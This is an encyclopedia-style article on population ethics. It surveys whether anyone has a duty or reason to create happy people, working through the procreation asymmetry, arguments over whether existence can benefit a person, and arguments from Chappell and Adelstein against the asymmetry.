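# Procreative obligations: whether we owe it to anyone, or to the world, to create new beings

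## What a duty to create someone would be

A procreative duty is an obligation to bring a new being into existence. Philosophers discuss such duties in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist, how many will exist and how well their lives will go. Some reasons to have children concern those already alive, such as a couple's wish for company, a family's wish for an heir or a shrinking country's need for taxpayers. The dispute in population ethics is mostly about whether the good life a new being would have is also a reason to create it, and whether that reason could be strong enough to make not creating it wrong.

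Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, isolates this kind of reason by imagining two buttons. One causes a man called Zeke to exist and live through 60 years of suffering with no happiness. The other causes Eve to exist and have 60 years of happiness with no suffering. Pressing either button would not make anyone who exists independently of it better or worse off. Most people think that it would be wrong to press Zeke's button, but that you may either press Eve's or leave it unpressed.

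McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, ascribes these judgements to most people, "or at least most secular people in the West". John Broome, quoted in Frick (2014), *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, argued against the verdict about Eve for almost fifteen years and still felt drawn to it. Broome also pointed out that when we value road safety, we routinely ignore the descendants that the people saved will go on to have, even though the descendants' total welfare would usually be far greater than that of the people saved. This is some evidence that people act on the verdict about Eve, though planners might leave descendants out merely because they are hard to count.

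### The terms

A life worth living is one whose goods outweigh its evils for the one who lives it. Eve's life is an extreme example, but a child with a chronic illness also has a life worth living if friendships and pleasures more than make up for the pain. In the literature, a "happy life" means any life worth living and a "miserable life" means one whose evils outweigh its goods, so a "happy" person may be gloomy on many days. A life spent wholly in a coma, with nothing good or bad in it, is neither. Philosophers disagree about what the goods are (pleasure, satisfied desires, achievement), but the arguments about creation mostly do not depend on the answer.

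A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if there is a reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, whatever the consequences for others. A parked car has no moral status, though damaging it can wrong its owner.

A pro tanto reason counts in favour of an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. If you promised to meet a friend for lunch, you have a pro tanto reason to go. If a neighbour collapses as you leave the house, you have a stronger reason to stay and call an ambulance. Staying is then your duty all things considered, meaning your duty once every reason has been weighed. Saying that there is a reason to create Eve is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that we must create her.

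A requiring reason makes an act obligatory unless something defeats it, while a permitting reason can make an otherwise wrong act permissible without making it obligatory. Pummer illustrates the difference with a boulder rolling towards a stranger. If you can block it by pressing a button that raises a wall, without losing anything yourself, the stranger's life gives you a requiring reason and you must press the button. If you can stop the boulder only by putting your legs in front of it, you still have that requiring reason, but the loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason to hold back, so you may either save the stranger or not. If saving the stranger would only muddy your shoes, you would also have a permitting reason to hold back, but it would be far too weak to make holding back permissible.

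Finally, a directed duty is one that an agent owes to a particular party, who is wronged if the agent breaches it (May 2015, *Directed Duties*). The standard example is a promise. If Jane promised Sam a lift and left him at the station, she wronged Sam and not just the world at large. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* adds that Sam is then the proper person to receive her apology and has the power to forgive her.

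A duty to create Eve fits this pattern badly. If you breach it, Eve never exists, so there is no Eve for you to have wronged or to apologise to. You might owe it to a living person to have a child, for example because you promised your partner, but you could not owe it to the child. So a duty grounded in Eve's own happiness must, it seems, be undirected. Whether undirected duties exist is controversial. In *Problems of Population Theory*, McMahan (1981) discusses Thomas Schwartz's view that nothing can be morally required of us unless we owe it to someone, and complains that Schwartz's only ground for it was that he could not see how it could be otherwise.

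### Two claims that seem hard to hold together

Philosophers call the pair of verdicts on Zeke and Eve, once they are generalised, the procreation asymmetry. Its normative form, which is about reasons, consists of two claims:

- If a person would have a miserable life, that fact is in itself a strong moral reason not to create the person.
- If a person would have a happy life, that fact is in itself no moral reason to create the person.

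The evaluative form is the claim that, other things equal, creating a miserable life makes the world worse, but creating a happy life does not make it better.

Someone can accept one form and reject the other. They might think that a world with Eve in it is better, yet deny that anybody has a moral reason to make the world better as such. Pummer takes no position on whether Eve improves the world, because on his account the value of outcomes never generates a requirement by itself. You must save a drowning child because of the complaint the child would have if you let it die. Consequentialists, who derive what we ought to do from the value of outcomes, need the evaluative form to establish the normative one. Frick instead holds that the evaluative form is true because the normative one is.

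"No reason" is also open to interpretation. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, reads it as "no requiring reason". On that reading, creating Eve could be generous and praiseworthy, and the asymmetry would deny only that her happiness can oblige anyone to create her.

The asymmetry entered the literature through a defence of utilitarianism. Critics had objected that utilitarianism would oblige us to have as many children as possible, so long as the children would be happy on balance. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that the objection rests on a confusion about whose happiness is at stake. He set aside indirect effects, such as the good a child might do its parents, and asked whose happiness increases when a happy child comes into existence. The existing population is no happier than before, and the child is not happier than it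 used to be, because it did not exist before. He compared the objectors to a king who announces that his subjects' happiness is about to rise because he is annexing a city of very happy Martians, which will raise the average without making any particular subject happier.

Narveson saw that this reasoning might also clear us of any duty to avoid having miserable children. His answer appeals to the logical form of duties. The duty to relieve suffering is that, for every person, if that person is suffering, you should reduce the suffering. You comply if no such person exists or if you help the one who does. You break it only if there is an actual sufferer whom you have failed. A couple who have a miserable child they could have avoided having bring such a sufferer into existence. But if they stay childless, they break no duty to make people happy, because there is no child they are failing to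 make happy. Similarly, Narveson argued, we must keep the promises we make, but nobody thinks we must make as many as possible.

The logic is sound, but it only works because Narveson treats every duty as a duty regarding persons. Someone who thinks we should increase happiness, whoever has it, will formulate the duty differently, and the childless couple may well be in breach of that duty. So the argument shows what follows from a person-centred morality but does not establish whether morality is person-centred. It also has an awkward consequence: if we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, we would break it by having any child who would be less happy than that, which means almost any child. This was one of Narveson's reasons for denying that there is such a duty.

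The view's slogan comes from a 1973 paper by Jan Narveson: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." In 1981 McMahan gave the name "the Asymmetry" to the pair of claims that we have a strong reason not to create a miserable life, but "no (or only a relatively weak)" reason to create a happy one. His wording therefore allows for a weak reason to create happy people.

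That parenthesis covers a different position, the weak asymmetry. On this view there is a reason to create Eve, but it is weaker than the reason not to create someone who would be equally miserable. The view draws on the ordinary thought that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, argues that this thought can support only the weak asymmetry, because a weaker reason to benefit is still a reason. Frick defends the strict version but agrees that the ordinary thought cannot support it. We think there are weighty reasons to benefit people who already exist, so giving benefits less weight in general cannot explain why there would be no reason at all when the benefit is a life.

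People who hold a symmetry view think we have reason not to create a miserable life and, likewise, reason to create a happy one. Pummer wrote in *Adding Happy People* that we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives on other planets as we would have to prevent trillions of miserable ones, but by 2024 he was defending the asymmetry.

### The total view

The best-known route to a symmetry view is the total view, which says that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. The survey article *Population Ethics* compares a world of 100 people at welfare level 10 with a world of 200 people at level 5. Both contain 1,000 units of welfare, so on the total view they are equally good. Adding a person at level 5 to either world, without affecting anyone else, would make it better by 5 units, as much as raising an existing person's welfare by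 5 would.

The total view ranks outcomes but does not by itself imply any duties. If we add the principle that we must always bring about the best available outcome, we get total utilitarianism, which does imply procreative duties. Pummer points out that it could require us to let everyone now alive suffer enormous losses so that the far future contains 10^40 happy people, even if it would otherwise have contained 10^20.

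### Choosing between two possible children

A case that Derek Parfit made famous makes it hard to avoid such conclusions by ignoring the welfare of anyone whose existence depends on our choice. In Frick's version, a woman has decided to have a child. She can conceive at one time and have X, who will be moderately happy, or at another time and have Y, who will be very happy. She could easily choose the second time, without any sacrifice. X and Y are different people, since a different conception produces a different child. Almost everyone thinks that she has a strong reason to have Y.

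Suppose instead that a woman is already pregnant with X, and a simple procedure with no drawbacks would make X very happy instead of moderately happy. She too has a strong reason to choose the better life, because X will be worse off if she refuses. This explanation doesn't apply in the non-identity case, where X has a good life and would otherwise never have existed. Parfit thought this difference doesn't matter morally if the effects are otherwise equivalent. Frick leaves open that it does matter to some extent, because a mother who refuses the procedure wrongs her child, whereas a mother who has X in place of Y arguably wrongs no one.

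An example from McMahan suggests that the judgement about Y is not really about avoiding suffering. A woman has a condition that would leave any child she conceives with almost no sense of smell, so the child would enjoy food less. Six weeks of medication would cure her, but she and her partner are impatient and conceive at once. Most of us think she ought to have waited, though the only predictable difference is that a different child, conceived later, would have had more good in its life.

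Pummer describes a large-scale case with the same structure. He imagines a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people now alive but would greatly raise welfare among the trillions who live two centuries from now and later. The policy would also change when people meet and conceive, so that after two centuries nobody alive would have existed without it. If we carry on as usual, the people who live then will have happy lives, and they would never have existed under the policy. We still seem to be required to adopt it.

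Any theory of procreation has to address this case and the asymmetry together, because an explanation of one tends to undermine the other. The reason to have Y rather than X appears to be the extra good in Y's life. If that good counts when the alternative is X, it is hard to see why it wouldn't count when the alternative is nobody. The total view counts it in both cases, so it gives the right answer about X and Y but conflicts with the common verdict on Eve. A theory that never counts it is consistent with that verdict but gives no reason to choose Y over X.

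Narveson faced this problem early on. In a later essay he added a rule that parents who can choose between possible children should have the happier one. McMahan objected that the rest of the theory, in which only effects on people for better or worse mattered, did not support the rule, because parents who break it make no one worse off than he or she would otherwise have been. More than forty years later, Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, still called an adequate defence of the asymmetry surprisingly difficult to give.

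The judgement about X and Y concerns only which child the woman should have if she has one. It is compatible with her having none, so it is not itself a procreative duty.

### From a good life to a duty

To get from Eve's happiness to an obligation to press her button, an argument has to establish four things.

1. Existence benefits Eve. Narveson denied this on the ground that there is no earlier or alternative state of Eve with which to compare her life. Defenders of the total view can do without a benefit to Eve in the comparative sense if they can show that the world is better for containing her.

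2. The benefit gives someone a reason to create her. This does not follow automatically, and Frick, for one, holds that our reasons to confer welfare on people are conditional on their existence.

3. The reason is of the requiring kind. Pummer accepts that Eve's happiness counts in favour of creating her but gives it only permitting force.

4. Nothing defeats the requirement. The button case makes this trivial by stipulating that pressing is free. Actual parents face pregnancy and years of care, and what they spend on a new child they cannot spend on people who already exist.

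## Whether coming into existence can benefit anyone

Several philosophers conclude that existing cannot be better for anyone than never existing. A benefit usually leaves people better off than they would otherwise have been, and if nobody presses Eve's button, there is no Eve to be worse off. It may still seem obvious that pressing the button benefits her, since she would enjoy her 60 happy years.

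### The missing subject

The best-known version of the argument comes from Broome. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, break it into premises. Applied to Eve, they are roughly these:

1. If existing is better for Eve than never existing, then never existing is worse for her than existing.
2. If never existing is worse for Eve than existing, then it would still be worse for her if she never existed.
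3. If Eve never existed, nothing could be better or worse for her, because there would be no Eve.

It follows that existing is not better for Eve than never existing. If we swap "better" and "worse", the same steps show that existing is not worse for Zeke.

Bykvist (2007), in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, accepts all three premises. He defends the second by pointing out that a comparative benefit is a gain. A lottery winner has gained because she would have been poorer without the prize. But if Eve had never existed, things would not have gone worse for her, because they would not have gone any way for her at all. The third premise rests on actualism, the view that a thing has properties and stands in relations only in worlds where it exists.

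Philosophers have rejected each of the premises. Jesper Ryberg rejects the first, holding that existing can be better for Eve than not existing, even though not existing would not be worse for her. Bykvist compares this to saying that Ann is taller than Bob but Bob is not shorter than Ann, and it is hard to see what "better" would mean on Ryberg's view.

Nils Holtug rejects the second premise. "Better for" relates a person and two states of affairs. If Eve exists, the relation can hold, because we can describe the state in which she never exists even though it doesn't obtain. If she never existed, it could not hold, because there would be no person to relate to the two states. So Eve can truly say that her life is better for her than never existing, without implying that she would have been worse off if she had never existed. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Better to be than not to be?*, reach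 a similar position by analysing value in terms of the attitudes we ought to have. They imagine a guardian angel who cares only about one person. Zeke's angel would prefer that he never exist, and they take this to mean that never existing is better for him.

Holtug also assigned non-existence a value of zero for the person who never exists. He reasoned that a life with nothing good or bad in it has zero value for the person living it, and that nothing good or bad befalls someone who never exists either. Broome objected that having no value is different from having zero value, just as logic has no temperature rather than a temperature of zero. Bykvist adds that something can be neutral for someone, or good for them, only if that person exists. If the absence of good and bad were enough, the number 6 would be neutral for you. And if non-existence had zero value, an egalitarian who wanted everyone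 equally well off would have to bring all living people down to zero to match the people who never exist.

Bykvist's more serious objection to Holtug concerns what we should do. Suppose that an act is wrong if it is worse for someone and better for no one, and not wrong if it is worse for no one. If you press Zeke's button, Zeke exists, his existence is worse for him, and you acted wrongly. If you don't press it, there is no Zeke for whom pressing would have been worse, so pressing would not have been wrong. You would therefore have to know whether you were going to press the button before you could work out whether you may. An even stranger result follows if you choose between creating Zeke and creating another equally miserable person, because whichever one you create, it would have been right to create the other. Holtug and Ryberg can avoid these results by judging acts by the good and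 bad states in each outcome. Bykvist replies that the comparison with non-existence is then redundant.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject the third premise. We can talk sensibly about the children Nelson would have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar, and one of them might have had a wonderful life. They think this is enough to make never being born worse for that child. The child has no level of well-being, but we need only identify a level of well-being in a life that we regard as equivalent to never existing. On their view, our decision doesn't change whether never existing is better for Zeke. On Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view, never existing is better for Zeke while we are deciding, but stops being better for him once we have irrevocably decided not to create him.

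This stability comes from a very thin notion of a person. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that we can rank outcomes for someone's sake even if the person is purely fictional. We can do this for a character in a novel, but the character doesn't gain or lose anything, and Bykvist's argument was about gains and losses. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, object that the metaphysical argument against such comparisons proves too much. They suggest analysing "better for" as a relation between two possible lives, with no person as a third term. On their account, non-existent people can still stand in such relations, but it remains open whether existing is ever better than not existing.

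### Good for someone without being better

An argument for creating Eve may not need to show that existing would be better for her than never existing. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, assumes that existing can't be better for anyone than never existing, but holds that it can be good for them. Eve's life is good for her if what it contains makes it worth living, and this doesn't imply that never existing would have been bad for her. If her life is good for her, you benefit her by creating her.

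McMahan calls a benefit existential if the person who receives it exists only because of the act that confers it. An ordinary benefit goes to someone whose existence doesn't depend on that act, such as a patient whose life a surgeon saves. The same good can be both kinds of benefit, relative to different acts. If someone creates Eve by pressing a button and a friend later gives her a present, the present is an ordinary benefit relative to the friend's act. It is an existential benefit relative to pressing the button, at least if we credit that act with everything good that happens in her life, which some philosophers would not.

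Existential benefits can still be compared with each other when the same person would receive them. McMahan imagines that you can create a person who will live to 80, create the same person but with a life that ends at 60, or create nobody. Both lives are worth living, so either would be an existential benefit. The longer life is better for this person than the shorter one, though neither is better for him than never existing. Such cases are rare, because most changes to the circumstances of conception produce a different person.

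Bykvist draws the same distinction in different terms, saying that creating someone can give her an absolute benefit, meaning a state that is good for her, but never a comparative one. He denies that a benefit must leave you better off than you would otherwise have been. In his example, I can cause you either intense pleasure or even more intense pleasure. If I choose the lesser pleasure, I still benefit you, though you would have been better off with the greater one. The beneficiary or victim also doesn't have to exist at the time of the act. In Parfit's example, a man leaves broken glass in the woods, and it later wounds a child who wasn't yet born when he left it.

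These examples show that "benefit" is more flexible than the complaint assumes, but they don't fully match Eve's case. The person who gets the lesser pleasure can compare it with the greater one, and the wounded child can compare being wounded with walking in the woods unharmed. McMahan concedes that ordinary benefits and harms always have some comparative element that most existential ones lack.

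This difference might affect how much an existential benefit matters. Bykvist leaves the question open. He does point out that people who see a moral difference between contraception and late abortion could appeal to it, since a late abortion may deprive someone who already exists. McMahan tests the question with a choice between two acts:

- Act A brings it about that a person who lives to 80 comes into existence instead of a different person who would live to 60.
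- Act B enables someone who will exist in any case to live to 80 instead of 60.

If you do A, the person who dies at 60 can complain that B would have given him another 20 years and been worse for no one. McMahan calls this a bitter thought. If you do B, nobody has such a thought, since the person who exists only because you did not do A can be glad of his 60 years, and the one who would have lived to 80 never exists. McMahan takes this as some support for giving existential benefits less weight than ordinary ones. He doesn't give them zero weight, because when nothing else is at stake it still seems better to create the person who will live to 80 than the one who will live to 60. However, the test is not neutral, because it counts only the complaints of people who exist in the outcome. It was therefore bound to favour B, since failing to do B leaves an existing person with a complaint. McMahan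 himself is drawn to Parfit's view that A and B are equally good.

### The miserable life

The missing-subject argument against existential benefits, which someone might use to avoid a duty to create Eve, applies to Zeke as well. If only comparative harms count as harms, you do not harm Zeke by giving him 60 years of suffering.

David Heyd holds that only people who are actual at some time matter morally, and he accepts the consequence that Zeke's misery is no reason against creating him. McMahan replies that there would then be no reason to avoid creating someone who would spend decades in agony, even if neither suicide nor euthanasia could release him. Almost nobody can believe this. According to McMahan, the best explanation of the reason against creating Zeke is that his existence would be bad for him, though not worse for him than never existing. If we say this about Zeke, we have no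 obvious reason not to say that Eve's existence would be good for her.

We could instead explain our reason not to create Zeke by saying that suffering is impersonally bad, whether or not it harms anyone. But the difficulty remains, as McMahan points out in reply to Christopher Belshaw, who defends the procreation asymmetry. If suffering can be impersonally bad, happiness should be able to be impersonally good. We could also grant that Eve's life would benefit her but deny that the benefit is a reason to create her, as theories that tie our reasons to people's complaints do. These theories object to the second step of the argument for a duty rather than the first.

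### Worse than nothing but never better

Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, explores asymmetric comparativism, a view that treats Eve and Zeke differently at the first step. On this view, a miserable existence is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy existence is neither better nor worse for her than never existing, nor equally good. Nebel says that the two are incommensurable, so we may reasonably prefer either.

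Nebel's explanation begins with early death. Suppose an asteroid might kill everyone tomorrow. Ziggy is a zygote, Addie is 20, and if the asteroid misses, both will live happily to 80. Many people think the asteroid would be worse for Addie, though Ziggy would lose 20 more years than she would. Now suppose instead that if the asteroid misses, both will suffer horribly until they die at 80. The asteroid would then be a mercy to both, but Nebel thinks it would be a greater mercy to Ziggy, because it would spare him 20 more years of suffering.

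On McMahan's account of the badness of death, Ziggy has little interest in his future happiness because he lacks psychological connection to his later self. This explains the first judgement. But he would then also have little interest in avoiding his future misery, so the account gets the second judgement wrong unless something is added to it. Nebel therefore looks for a different explanation.

He finds it in desires that have a condition. He wants a dentist to fill his cavity if he is alive next week, but he doesn't want this if he is dead. There are three possible outcomes:

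- He is alive and has the filling, so the desire is satisfied.
- He is alive without the filling, so the desire is frustrated.
- He is dead, so the desire is cancelled.

Nebel proposes that if you want p on the condition that q, then, other things equal, you must prefer that the statement "if q, then p" be true. This statement is a material conditional, which is false only when q is true and p is false, so it is false if your desire is frustrated and true if your desire is satisfied or cancelled. You must therefore prefer either satisfaction or cancellation to frustration, but the desire itself doesn't require you to prefer satisfaction to cancellation.

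Nebel then applies the same structure to what is good for a person. Something is good for her on a condition if we ought to want it for her sake on that condition. Parfit imagined a free drug whose only effect is to make you want more of it. Once you want more, getting it may be better for you than not getting it, but you are arguably no better off than if you had never wanted it. Nebel suggests that most of the important goods in life are conditional in this way on plans, abilities or interests that a zygote lacks. Death therefore cancels these goods for Ziggy but frustrates them for Addie. If their futures would be miserable, death spares Ziggy more frustration than it spares Addie.

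The last step is to suppose that everything good for a person is conditional on something that entails her existence. If Eve never exists, all the goods in her life are cancelled, and having them satisfied would have been no better for her. Zeke's life is full of frustrated goods, and it would have been better for him if they had been cancelled. This gives asymmetric comparativism, the view that existing can be worse for a person than never existing, but cannot be better.

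Much depends on the link between conditional desires and material conditionals. Someone could hold that a conditional desire doesn't apply to cases in which its condition fails. It would then rank satisfaction above frustration but wouldn't rank either against cancellation, so Zeke's existence would no longer count as worse than nonexistence. Nebel answers with the example of wanting to scratch your nose if it itches, where you should prefer no itch to an itch that you can't scratch. But an itch is unpleasant anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the desire explains why you should prefer no itch. He presents his account as an explanation of how the view could be true, and he expects simple hedonists to reject it. He also has to assume that the missing-subject argument fails, since he compares Zeke's existence with nonexistence. Critics could also raise an anti-natalist objection, because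 even happy lives contain some frustration.

Even if Nebel is right, Eve's life may still be good for her in McMahan's sense. Asymmetric comparativism rules out the argument that we should create her because it would be better for her, but not the argument that we should create her because it would be good for her.

### To whom the duty would be owed

If you breach a duty not to create Zeke, he exists and can resent what you did. Nebel holds that creating someone like him would wrong him. But if you breach a duty to create Eve, there is no such victim. Melinda Roberts and David Wasserman remark that few of us believe we can wrong people by not creating them.

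The duty is hard to defend as one we owe to Eve as a merely possible person. On Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's view, we could say that never existing is worse for her. But if a purely fictional person can meet their conditions for "worse for", meeting them can't be enough to give someone a claim on us. There are also far too many possible people for each to have a claim to be created. A couple who conceive a child tonight leave out the different child they would have conceived tomorrow, and countless others. If each had a claim, the couple would fail nearly all of them whatever they did.

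A duty to create Eve that is owed to a living person, such as a partner to whom you promised a child, depends on that person rather than on Eve. The partner can release you from the promise, and Eve's prospects would be just as good after the release as before. So Eve's happiness did not ground the duty.

That leaves an undirected duty, which needs no claimant because it is owed to no one. But it is unlike the duties we know best. When we fail to rescue someone, her loss explains both why we acted wrongly and why she may complain. If we failed in a duty to create someone, the good of a particular person would explain the wrong, though no one had lost that good. This may be part of why, as McMahan reports, most people who accept a reason to create happy people resist calling it a duty, even when no reason counts against creating them.

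Some moral theories exclude undirected duties of this kind. Kant held that persons are ends in themselves, which we must respect, rather than ends to bring about. Respect for persons therefore governs how we treat people who exist or will exist, and doesn't require us to produce more of them. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon hold that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Zeke could reasonably reject a principle that permitted people to create lives like his. But if a principle permits us to leave Eve's button alone and we do so, Eve will never exist to reject the principle. A Kantian or contractualist who thinks that every duty corresponds to someone's claim will therefore deny that Eve's happiness could oblige us to create her.

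The best reply appeals to the non-identity case. The woman seems to act wrongly if she has X instead of the happier Y, but her choice is not worse for anyone who ever lives, as McMahan points out about a choice of this kind. If she does act wrongly, some duties don't correspond to anyone's claim, so the absence of a victim can't by itself rule out a duty to create Eve.

Scanlon can accept this, because he meant his theory to cover only the part of morality about what we owe to each other. A contractualist who extends it to all of morality must either give up the judgement about X and Y or find a third party whom the woman has wronged.

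## Arguments that a good life is a reason to create it

### The argument from benefit

The simplest argument for pressing Eve's button treats creating her as one more way of doing somebody good:

1. We have a pro tanto reason to benefit people when we can.
2. Creating Eve would benefit her.
3. So we have a pro tanto reason to create Eve.

Anyone who thinks a benefit must leave you better off than you would otherwise have been will reject premise 2. If existential benefits are real benefits, as McMahan holds, the argument depends on what premise 1 means. On a narrow reading, we have reason to benefit people who exist or will exist whatever we do. Eve is not one of them, so the conclusion doesn't follow. On a wide reading, we have reason to confer benefits on anyone at all, including people who will exist only if we confer them. The conclusion then follows, but premise 1 is so close to the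 conclusion that nobody who doubts the conclusion will grant the premise.

Ordinary examples can't settle which reading is right. When we feed a hungry man or teach a child to read, the beneficiary exists anyway, so we have a reason to help on both readings. The non-identity case is more useful, because Y will exist only if the woman chooses to have Y, and the good in Y's life still seems to count. Frick replies that our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existence, so the woman should have Y rather than X but needn't have a child at all. The wide reading therefore needs other support.

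### The argument from symmetry

Almost everyone agrees about Zeke, so it makes sense to start from him:

1. The misery in Zeke's life is a reason not to create him.
2. If misery is a reason not to create someone, then happiness is a reason to create someone, unless some difference between the two explains why only misery counts.
3. There is no such difference.
4. So the happiness in Eve's life is a reason to create her.

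Premise 3 is hard to establish because it denies that a relevant difference exists, and the best anyone can do is examine the candidates. If harms merely matter more than benefits, Eve's happiness is still a reason to create her, though a weaker one. A strict negative utilitarian, who ranks outcomes only by how much suffering they contain, can point to a difference. But on that view, making a contented person happier is no improvement, and defenders of the asymmetry usually favour making people happy. A more promising candidate is that Zeke could complain that you created him, whereas Eve could never complain that you didn't create her.

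*Population Ethics* challenges all such explanations by comparing two worlds. In one, nearly everyone has an excellent life, but a few people have a disease that makes their lives not worth living. The other is empty. If happiness counts for nothing, the empty world is better because it contains no misery, yet most people would prefer the populated one.

Defenders of the asymmetry can soften this result by saying that happiness weakens the reasons against creating people but isn't itself a reason to create them. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, calls such a factor a dampener and compares it to a shock absorber. But a dampener can at most remove the objection to the populated world, so it can't make that world better than the empty one. Anyone who thinks the populated world is better has to count the happiness in its favour, at least when comparing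 the value of outcomes.

### Lives that are plainly worth creating

Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, thinks that the asymmetry appeals to us only because we confuse it with more plausible claims. His own argument is short:

1. It is good that awesome lives come to exist.
2. We generally have some moral reason to make the world better.
3. So we generally have some moral reason to bring awesome lives into existence.

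An awesome life is one of very high quality by whatever standard you think matters, which might mean one that combines happiness with loving relationships and creative achievement. Chappell finds premise 1 highly plausible in its own right and suspects that people reject it because they fear it implies a duty to have children. Since they are sure that nobody has such a duty, he thinks, they conclude that there is nothing good about adding happy lives.

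It is a mistake to infer that creating good lives isn't good from the fact that we have no duty to create them. Chappell calls this inference "No Duty ⇒ No Good". Even if you have no duty to give all you can to the global poor, it would be very odd to conclude that their welfare doesn't matter. A better explanation for having no such duty is that giving so much would demand too much of you. Chappell explains our freedom not to have children in the same way.

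To test this, he imagines a case that involves almost no sacrifice. A colony of flourishing people will pop into existence in a distant realm that nobody else can reach, unless you pluck and eat a particular apple. Chappell thinks you clearly have a good reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong. He didn't need so strong a claim in an earlier blog post, *Good Lives and Procreative Duties* (2014), where he suggested that the good at stake might not give us requiring reasons at all.

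In the apple case you only have to refrain from doing something. Chappell designed it this way to make the comparison fair, since our duty regarding Zeke is also a duty to refrain. But the colony is already on its way, so eating the apple can feel like taking something from people who were going to exist. Eve's button lacks this feature. Pressing it is no burden, yet if McMahan is right, most people think you may leave it unpressed. If the burdens of parenthood were all that excused us from creating happy people, they should think you must press it. Chappell needs a reply to this, perhaps that people carry their attitudes to real procreation over into the button case, or that one Eve moves us less than a whole colony.

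Frick won't accept premise 1 as a starting point, because he holds that claims about the value of new lives depend on claims about our reasons to create them. Pummer could accept the conclusion if "some moral reason" includes permitting reasons, but he would deny that this reason makes eating the apple wrong.

Chappell also discusses a case from Melinda Roberts that seems to count against his view. Ann's quality of life is close to zero. You can raise it to a certain level for several decades, or create Ben, who would live at that level for about as long. It seems clear that you ought to help Ann. The total view has trouble with such cases because, as *Population Ethics* acknowledges, it implies that creating a new person at level 100 is better than raising an existing person from level 1 to level 100.

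Chappell thinks the case shows at most that Ben's happiness counts for less. We might favour Ann because she is badly off, whereas Ben would have no welfare, good or bad, if we didn't create him. To check this, Chappell replaces Ann with Annabelle, who is already doing very well, and finds it less clear that we should help her rather than create Ben. Readers who would still favour Annabelle may think that people who will exist whatever we decide have a stronger claim on us.

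This partiality must not extend to miserable lives. Suppose you can either prevent Moe's miserable life or spare Ann a smaller harm. If you discount Moe's interests because he doesn't exist yet, you will help Ann, Moe will come to exist, and you will predictably regret having discounted his interests. Discounting Ben's interests doesn't lead to this regret, because if you help Ann instead, Ben never exists. Chappell therefore suggests that we may discount a possible person's interest in existing, but not his interest in not existing, which gives us the weak asymmetry. However, the regret test would also let us discount Ben's interest to zero, so only judgements like the one about the apple keep the discount partial.

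### Adelstein's sequence of buttons

Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, argues for the same conclusion from principles that even people who accept the asymmetry might share. In the thought experiment, you can press two buttons, one after the other.

- The creation button creates a happy person who will live to 70. It also gives an extra year of life to a 70-year-old stranger.
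- The extension button works only after you have pressed the creation button. It lets the new person live to 90 instead of 70, but cancels the stranger's extra year.

| What you press | Stranger | New person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No extra year | Never exists |
| Creation button only | One extra year | Lives to 70 |
| Both buttons | No extra year | Lives to 90 |

The argument then runs:

1. You should press the creation button, even if the extension button will then be available. (Generative Improvement)
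2. Once you have pressed the creation button, you should press the extension button. (Modification Improvement)
3. If you should press a sequence of buttons, you should also press a single button with the same effects. (Sequential Desirability)
4. So you should press a button that does nothing except create a happy person who will live to 90.

Adelstein uses "should" to mean that you have most reason to do something, so his conclusion is not that anyone is obliged to create people. He supports premise 1 by pointing out that the creation button makes the stranger better off and nobody worse off. Premise 2 seems right because the new person is now certain to exist and would gain 20 years, while the stranger would lose one.

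Denying Sequential Desirability would be awkward, because you would have to say that you should press each button with your finger but shouldn't drop a paperclip that presses both. It also wouldn't help defenders of the asymmetry much, since they also want to deny that we have any reason to take a series of steps that merely ends with one more happy person.

The premise to deny is Generative Improvement. Apart from the new person's happiness, the creation button was attractive because it would give the stranger an extra year. But if you know that you will then press the extension button, you know that the stranger will never get that year. Your initial choice is therefore between changing nothing and adding a person who will live to 90, and according to the asymmetry, you have no reason to prefer adding the person. Reasoning back from your own future choices in this way is called backward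 induction.

Adelstein thinks this may be the most promising way to avoid the conclusion, but he finds it irrational. In a dialogue he invents, someone is about to create a baby, which will also help a stranger. A friend offers to give the baby 20 million times as much benefit if the stranger goes without. The would-be parent says the offer is too good to refuse, and so decides not to have the baby. Adelstein objects that if an act makes a further worthwhile option available, that should count in favour of the act, never against it. He adds that someone who reasons like this would prefer a worse creation button, which gave an existing person 8 units of welfare instead of 10, as long as it didn't unlock the extension button.

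These objections are weaker than they look. With the inferior button, the existing person actually keeps the 8 units. And an act can be worth doing later without giving us a reason to put ourselves in a position to do it. If you promise a friend your Saturday, you should keep the promise even if that is somewhat worse for other people, but that was no reason to make it. A defender of the asymmetry can say the same about the new person's extra 20 years. But Adelstein points out that this position has an odd consequence. Before you press anything, you have to hope that you won't press the extension button later, even though pressing it will then be right.

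He also gives a version about value. Pressing only the creation button has a better outcome than pressing nothing, and pressing both buttons has a better outcome still. If "better than" is transitive, adding the person who lives to 90 makes the world better. This version is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone's future choices, so backward induction doesn't help.

The defender could reply that adding a happy person makes two outcomes incomparable, and that one more year for a stranger is too little to change this. Similarly, if you can't rank two possible spouses, a very slight improvement in one of them won't let you rank them. Adelstein responds with a case in which the benefits are larger. The creation button now gives an existing person 70 more happy years, and the extension button cancels those years but gives the new person 300 more. The defender must now say either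 that even 70 years are not enough to make pressing the creation button an improvement, or that gaining the 300 years doesn't justify losing the 70.

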